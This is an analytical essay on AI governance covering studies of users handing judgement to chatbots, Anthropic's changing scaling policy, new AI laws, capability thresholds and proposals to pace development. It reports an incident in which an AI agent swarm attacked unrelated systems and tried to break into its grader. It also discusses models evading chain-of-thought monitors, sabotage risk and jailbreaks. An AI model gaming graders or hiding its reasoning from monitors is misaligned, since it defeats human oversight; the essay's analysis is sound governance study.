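Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But even at a rate of 1 in 2,000, 100 million conversations would include 50,000 severe cases. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

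In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It chose the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Users often sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. Some people who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a smaller set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know the cause. New Claude models came out around the same time, but the kind of people giving feedback may also have changed.

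Users gave riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This counts against Davidson's hope that consumers will reward whatever helps them flourish. Developers also use such ratings in training, so a model could learn to take over decisions because users rate it highly for doing so. But the ratings record what users thought at the time, and they may also reflect a real and lasting wish to let someone else decide.

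The study has important limits. It mostly measures the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what people did afterwards. It covers only one company's product and cannot show how often the same people would have let a friend decide instead. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

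A person can make poor decisions with a chatbot and still have as much political and economic influence as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that poor decisions could lead to lost influence. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, so if AI distorts its users' judgement, more of the economy's important work will reflect distorted values. The study doesn't test this, so while it is decent evidence that some individuals give up judgement to chatbots, it is very little evidence about whether humans are losing control of institutions.

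### The comparison with social media

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that checking answers one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over several months the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider others.

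A study of social media offers some support for this kind of feedback. It found that people who got positive reactions to posts expressing moral outrage became more likely to express outrage later. A chatbot could create a tighter feedback loop than a news feed, because it can write a new answer to each objection and may use a record of what worked last time.

Other findings are a reason for caution. Social media use was linked to higher well-being in some adolescents, lower well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest, so an average across all users could hide both the harm and the benefit. Li and colleagues also mention studies in which people felt less lonely, at least for a while, after using an AI companion.

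Li and colleagues argue by analogy with social media, and they say clearly that the comparison does not prove AI has the same effects. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, so even a perfect analogy would not show how much AI causes. The comparison is more useful for showing why slow harm is hard to establish. If a user who relies on an assistant is isolated, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated. To find out which, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who used AI less.

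### What employment data could show

Employment data could help to test whether AI is replacing human work, but totals alone would not show how many jobs it had replaced. Suppose call-centre employment fell by a tenth worldwide while it grew in one country with low wages. The growth might come from companies moving work there from more expensive countries, and the worldwide fall might come from weak demand or better websites rather than AI.

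Even a fall that AI had clearly caused would be almost no evidence about the later steps of the argument, in which institutions stop serving people. Agents who found other jobs, perhaps for less pay, could still strike, pay taxes and vote.

### Why capability thresholds would miss it

The AI systems in the town answered telephones, wrote news stories and processed benefit claims. A developer could test all three systems for every dangerous ability on its list, get reassuring results, and release them. As Chin points out, gradual loss of control has no single defining event.

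Human influence can also keep falling after AI capabilities stop improving. Suppose a model can do 60% of a country's office work. Employers use it for 10% in the first year and add another ten percentage points each year. By the sixth year it does all 60%, although its test scores have not changed. A threshold based on the model's abilities would have been met before the first year or not at all.

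Responsibility for a gradual loss of control would be spread thinly. If 10,000 employers automate at a similar rate, each accounts for about 0.01% of the change and could truthfully say that stopping would make almost no difference. The developer could say it only sold a useful product, and the government could say it only approved a cheaper service.

A developer could add a threshold for the ability to do most office jobs. But models would probably approach it one occupation at a time, and their effect on human influence would depend on how employers and governments used them. The developer would be unlikely to withhold a model that reached the threshold, because most customers would be paying for it to do office work.

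## If-then commitments and their record

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer to delay a model that has a specified capability until specified safeguards are in place. Several developers, for example, have promised to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until they have made it safe.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The primer's main example has six parts:

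| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Many more people could make chemical or biological weapons, because a model replaces the expert adviser they lack |
| Capability | The model gives a person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10% |
| Test | Anything from exam questions to laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes |
| Trigger | Results which suggest that the model is getting close to that capability |
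| Safeguards | Determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Delay | Until both safeguards work, the developer does not release the model or even store it |

If-then commitments combine methods for governing gradual and sudden risks. Developers test regularly to track a gradual rise in capability, and they plan their response to a danger that might begin abruptly. People who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will arrive can also accept the same commitment. Someone who expects it within a year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than testing.

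The test is the hardest part of an if-then commitment to get right. Researchers could not responsibly run the ideal test, which would be to ask amateurs to make a weapon, give half of them the model and see who succeeded. They could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise people over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most. Both options are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

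A model that does badly on such questions would probably be a poor weapons adviser. Doing well is much weaker evidence that it would be a good one, because answering questions is far easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

### How far below the danger level to act

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, and testing a model and preparing its safeguards take *L* months in total. The capability doubles *L/d* times while the developer gets ready, so the trigger has to be at or below this level:

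Trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

If *L* is 12 months and the danger begins with tasks that take a person 64 hours, the formula gives these triggers:

| Doubling time (d) | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 16-hour tasks |
| 4 months | 8 times | 8-hour tasks |
| 3 months | 16 times | 4-hour tasks |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1-hour tasks |

The recent speed-up in AI progress matters here because halving the doubling time squares the margin. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the developer has to cut its preparation time from twelve months to six to keep an eightfold margin. If a test might also underestimate a model's level by half, the trigger in the last row falls to 30-minute tasks.

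Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023 the first such policy from any company, originally included a margin of this kind. Its tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that pace, or 81-fold growth a year, it lasts about five.

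Anthropic never fully established the buffer. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish one, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly.

The same review, from October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because rushing had lowered their quality. Better tests are worth having, but adding three months to *L* multiplies the necessary margin by 1.7 if capabilities double every four months, and by 2.8 if they double every two months.

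The formula also needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete. A score on a fixed set of problems stops at 100%. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that limit by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test that every new model passes cannot show how far above the trigger a model is.

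### The first promises

Anthropic's 2023 policy modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. More capable models required more protection, and the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide that protection in time. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

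OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. OpenAI rated risks from low to critical. It would release a model only if safeguards brought the rating down to medium, and would stop developing one that remained critical. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but did not at first specify which safeguards each capability would require, so it left much of its response to be decided later.

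In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each company would define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own thresholds, and the Seoul text included no penalty for ignoring them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counts twelve companies that had frameworks by early 2026.

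Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. The Carnegie Endowment primer sketches a path from company policies to industry standards, outside audits and finally regulation, with the first laws possible after about two years. It also recommends an escape clause that lets a careful developer drop its commitments if a careless one is about to overtake it. The clause keeps careful companies competitive, but it makes every promise depend on how the least careful serious competitor behaves.

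### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. They also included stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

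These are the best examples of if-then commitments working, because two companies accepted extra costs before anyone had proved the danger. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, credits the earlier versions with pushing it to develop better classifiers. A company's account of its own policy is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers. Without a public deadline, other teams would have had good reasons to put them off.

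Anthropic also eased the standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, rather than only those working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company published the change, and stopping a skilled employee with authorised access may well have been unrealistic. But the episode showed that a company that writes its own standard can easily weaken it before having to comply.

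After more testing, it was still unclear how dangerous Anthropic's models were, a situation the company calls the "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

Anthropic had the same trouble with automated research. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, the new version of the policy no longer included the entry-level researcher threshold.

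### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic still thought its thresholds described real dangers. It had expected that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous and persuaded hardly anyone, and US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

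Some of the planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, has a five-level scale for the security of model weights. It considers the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The company withdrew the promise because it expected to face this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

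Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He also objected that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to find that it had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. He also doubted that a pause by one company would serve as a warning, because outsiders who saw no clear danger might dismiss it as an overreaction while rivals caught up.

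The point about incentives is the most convincing of these, because it applies even if everyone is honest. When a trigger has ruinous consequences, the people who run the test have a reason to doubt the result. The argument about competitors fits Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which cooperation collapsed when the threshold was too uncertain. AI developers face the same uncertainty, with far more money at stake.

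In place of the single list of requirements, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, covers four dangers:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
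| AI substitutes for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend such protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that can resist most states |
| AI with access to sensitive systems could plausibly sabotage them | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
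| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research | Research better security, log and analyse all critical AI development, and get an outside review | Make strong arguments about users, thieves, employees (including the chief executive) and the AI's own goals |

Most of Anthropic's own plan consists of research, monitoring and reporting. The company does not promise to meet the demanding requirements in the last column alone, but it says it will follow them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

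### The critics

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old system as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible. Some critics agreed that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had presented it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recounts that employees had told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

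In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter excused Karnofsky personally, saying he had always described the policy in more cautious terms. Another disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report promoting if-then commitments.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change did not violate its text. But the promise was useful largely because people relied on it. Some people took jobs at Anthropic or stopped criticising the company partly because of the promise, and they would have relied on it less if employees had described it as a plan that might change.

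The escape clause has also broadened over time, which makes this worse. Williams and Freund trace it from 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 goes further by letting Anthropic reach a threshold first. This matters because the old clause applied only when someone else was about to create the danger anyway, so Anthropic would add little to it.

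Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed the promise. Another researcher, known as davidad, supported the change. He thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as first steps towards an international agreement, but such an agreement no longer seemed plausible.

Williams and Freund were mostly negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the escape clause, or dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks. They prefer the third. They credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards, promising to try to match better ones at other companies if the cost is comparable, and reporting on models it uses only internally.

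They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Outside review is required only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant part of the report.

Williams and Freund's comparison leaves out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have made, such as holding any model that reached a threshold while outside experts examined the evidence for 60 days. A two-month delay would be costly but not ruinous, so the company would have less reason to deny that a model had reached the threshold. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before a release.

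### What happened next

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons that have both changed since the first report in February. Such changes may improve the thresholds, but they make it harder to tell whether risk has risen between reports.

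The new reports have made it easier to find mistakes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The August report disclosed that a gap in Anthropic's classifiers had lasted eleven months before anyone at the company noticed it, and Anthropic retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known kinds of weapons. Anthropic had believed the safeguards it promised were working. Developers therefore need to keep testing whether their safeguards work, as well as whether their models have become capable enough to require them.

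Anthropic was by then acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, according to a report on Webull, a trading platform. It had taken the same kind of precaution in May 2025, also without requiring proof that the threshold had been crossed.

The public goals that replaced firm requirements have had at least one success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The goal was for the system to match everything that outside hackers found in the company's reward programme. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had set the goal knowing it could probably reach it, whereas under the old policy it had based its requirements on what would make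 the risk low.

The threshold for automated research was the first real test of the new policy. *Anthropic* (2026), from the newsletter Ghosts in the Machine, noted that the company had admitted in its stock-market filing of 2 November that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only after it occurred. Every month of delay has to be added to *L*. If capabilities double every four months and the company notices six months late, the trigger should have been set at little more than a third of its level.

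On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy now counts a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

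Counting expected progress is an improvement, since a forecast gives more time than a measurement. Anthropic may also have found it easier to declare the threshold met once doing so no longer required a pause. Karnofsky had predicted this, and it counts in favour of the new design. But a declaration is useful only if it changes what someone does, and this one mainly committed the company to work already on its roadmap.

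On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy allowed this but no longer promised it. In April, Mowshowitz had pledged to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause is only a few days old, so it is too early to judge whether it meets those conditions, and withholding a model from the public does not by itself stop the company from training or using it.

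The pause shows that a company can act without a binding promise, but not that the promise was unnecessary, because outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy and cannot predict when it will end. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous but has not technically crossed it. On that view, the thresholds now indicate how a company thinks, and its decisions depend on its judgement.

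Anthropic no longer assumes that rules about individual models are enough. Its October roadmap acknowledged that they may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down.

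### What the law requires

Lawmakers have turned part of this voluntary system into legal duties:

| | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
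| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Define measurable levels of risk with safety margins; continue only if the risk is acceptable |

The state laws apply to large developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. In the EU, a developer that does not sign the code has to show another way of complying with the AI Act.

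None of these rules specifies a capability that triggers a particular safeguard. California requires a developer to explain how it sets and assesses its own thresholds. The EU code comes closest to a full if-then commitment. It calls for levels based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and makes going ahead conditional on the result. The developer still chooses the levels and decides what counts as acceptable.

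*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it would be. Lawmakers had some reason to leave the term undefined, because a capability threshold they wrote in 2024 could easily have been out of date by 2026.

But a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" than a commitment to delay a release by two months. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so its most ambitious goals need not become legal obligations. Independent audits would help establish whether a company had followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate.

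### Better thresholds

Companies' current thresholds for cyberattacks vary greatly in how easily anyone could check them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected those of the main developers. An experiment could test the threshold set by Magic, a small AI company, which is reached when its model makes it ten times cheaper for an expert to find new vulnerabilities. People could argue indefinitely about Google's, which depends on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold.

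Jackson and colleagues also criticise thresholds that rely only on capability tests, because the harm depends on what attackers and defenders do with the capability. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Take a simple attack on a hospital:

1. In an ordinary year, 100 groups try. Of these, 20% steal a password, and 30% of those with a password take over the network. That makes 6 successful attacks.
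2. A new model writes better fraudulent emails, so 40% of groups steal a password. There are now 12 successful attacks.
3. The model also makes attacks easier for beginners, so 400 groups try instead of 100. The number of successful attacks rises to 48.

A test of the model's emails would show that it had doubled the success rate of one step, while the harm had risen eightfold. A regulator could set a limit on the harm, such as 20 attacks a year, and work backwards to the capability that would cause it. The network also shows which evidence would be most useful, in this case the number of groups, because a range of 150 to 1,000 groups would mean 18 to 120 attacks. If police later established a count of 300 groups, the estimate would become 36 attacks.

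The network's weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve in a nuclear power station fails, and they know most of the ways a reactor can go wrong. Nobody has comparable records for new AI systems, which can fail or help attackers in ways that no expert thought to include. A network can make a guess look like a measurement, but unlike a phrase such as "severe scale", it shows where the guess is, so that other people can challenge it.

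Developers could also use several smaller triggers. The current Anthropic policy mentions the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements. One trigger might require an outside review, a higher one tighter security, and only the highest a delay. Reaching each trigger would have smaller consequences, so developers would be under less pressure to deny that they had reached it. A mistake about one trigger would also matter less if there were another before the point of danger.

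### Harms that no single model causes

Better thresholds would still apply to one developer's models at a time. Suppose a cyberattack requires three skills. One company's model has two, and another's has the third. Each company tests whether its model can carry out the whole attack, and neither model can. An attacker who subscribes to both services can succeed, although neither company has broken its commitment.

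Small contributions to a risk can add up in the same way. If ten developers each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add about 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years. An escape clause that lets a company proceed when it would add little risk could apply to all ten. Limiting the total would require something closer to an industry-wide cap, similar to a carbon budget.

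The formula also leaves out harm that builds up through ordinary use and harm from interactions between models, as when trading programs that each work as intended trigger one another's sales. The Carnegie Endowment primer accepts that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks made up of many small incidents, and suggests noticing and reacting to the incidents instead. That is reasonable if people can still react, but gradual disempowerment could weaken their ability to do so.

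Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a partial exception. The company declared the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress, which depends on many models, staff and computing power. The condition in an if-then commitment can therefore refer to something larger than a single model. Anthropic could commit to a response because one company could measure the rate and make the promise. When AI takes over work across a whole economy, no company has all the measurements, and none could reverse the change by withholding its own model.

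## Limits on the pace of AI development

A developer can keep every if-then commitment and still act too late if its models become dangerous before staff finish preparing the safeguards. To avoid this, it can start preparing earlier or use pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

A pace limit caps the rate of change, whereas a budget caps a total and a fixed limit marks a level at which a response must start. In the lake example, officials could set their trigger at 0.0575 if the phosphorus load grew by 0.002 a year, but had to set it at about 0.003 if the load grew by 0.01. Limiting growth to 0.002 a year would let them use the higher trigger. The load would still eventually reach the tipping point, so slower growth helps only if somebody builds the sewage plant before then.

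### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that nobody could have made good use of the pause people called for in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers to any serious degree. Amodei compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

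One reason for the change was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

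These reasons call for somewhat different remedies. A pace limit directly addresses the acceleration. The incident also supports a fixed limit, because agents that behave like this would be dangerous above a certain skill level no matter how slowly they reached it.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
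2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who backed the essay within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive dissented, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, a newsletter post. The sequel, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier:

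- **Risk assessments** whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators**, as in the September essay.
- **A speed limit**, under which a developer must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds** that stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

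Only the speed limit directly restricts the rate of progress. The capability thresholds amount to an if-then commitment with the force of law.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

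Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the advantage of the new one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, the work they do during the wait would have taken 1/*s* of the time with the new model:

Delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
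|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows development little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and slows it most when self-improvement is strongest. It works without anyone knowing in advance where a runaway process would begin. It also limits how many successive models, each built with the help of the one before, can be developed in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Twenty-six generations a year would still be very fast, so the 14-day wait is more useful as a trial of the rule than as protection.

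A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the last, three successive gains of 9% would raise capability by about 30% without any wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is about a ninth of the extra year Amodei hoped for. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, which should slow progress a little and puts the extra time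 to use. Anthropic, which dropped its earlier promise to pause, calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would tie the pace of AI development to progress in safety research rather than to fixed dates. Developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to staying below each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then move on to the next limit.

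One milestone Pachocki suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. They are less useful if a model can do the important reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their pretraining loss falls, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This is a strong argument for using loss, because it means loss tracks part of the danger as well as the capability.

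Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.7. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki does not know what the next capabilities will be, so the range is an extrapolation, not a measured danger threshold. Pachocki also does not say that the first limit should be set there.

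If it did, there would be little time before the milestone. An unreleased OpenAI model was already at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of decline Cotra and Denain calculated (0.156 a year), OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about 17 months and 0.68 in about 28.

An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would have developers pause together after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. A loss limit could take effect before anyone had identified the danger, so it offers some protection against abilities nobody thought to test for, but it would be harder to justify to those who would lose from the delay.

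OpenAI employees soon said that the company was not making a specific proposal, as David Manheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. No one can judge the plan until the milestone is precisely defined. Developers could claim to have met a vague milestone whenever they wanted to continue, while an overly demanding one would make a temporary limit permanent, which many developers would probably refuse to accept.

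### Computing power

The operations in a training run are the additions and multiplications that the computers perform. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for legal duties.

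California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds determine which developers have duties such as publishing a safety framework, but they don't cap the size of a model.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. A law that relied only on a 10^26 threshold would miss these models, some of which advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

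Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations. If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the operations each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years, and the lower threshold would then miss it too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

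Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A pace limit could therefore apply to all the computing power a company uses to improve capabilities, rather than to one training run. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define that total so that companies could not escape the limit by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety work and outside access to models, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than leave out capability research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period needs a similar definition, because staff can still use a new model for safety and security research during that time.

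Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argues for capping computing power because limits on finished models leave research untouched. A limit on models alone could turn steady progress into a sudden risk. If such a limit lasted two years and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first model built afterward could use the same hardware nine times as efficiently. Anyone who stole the research could make that jump sooner.

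### Pretraining loss

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. The table adds two more OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
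| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

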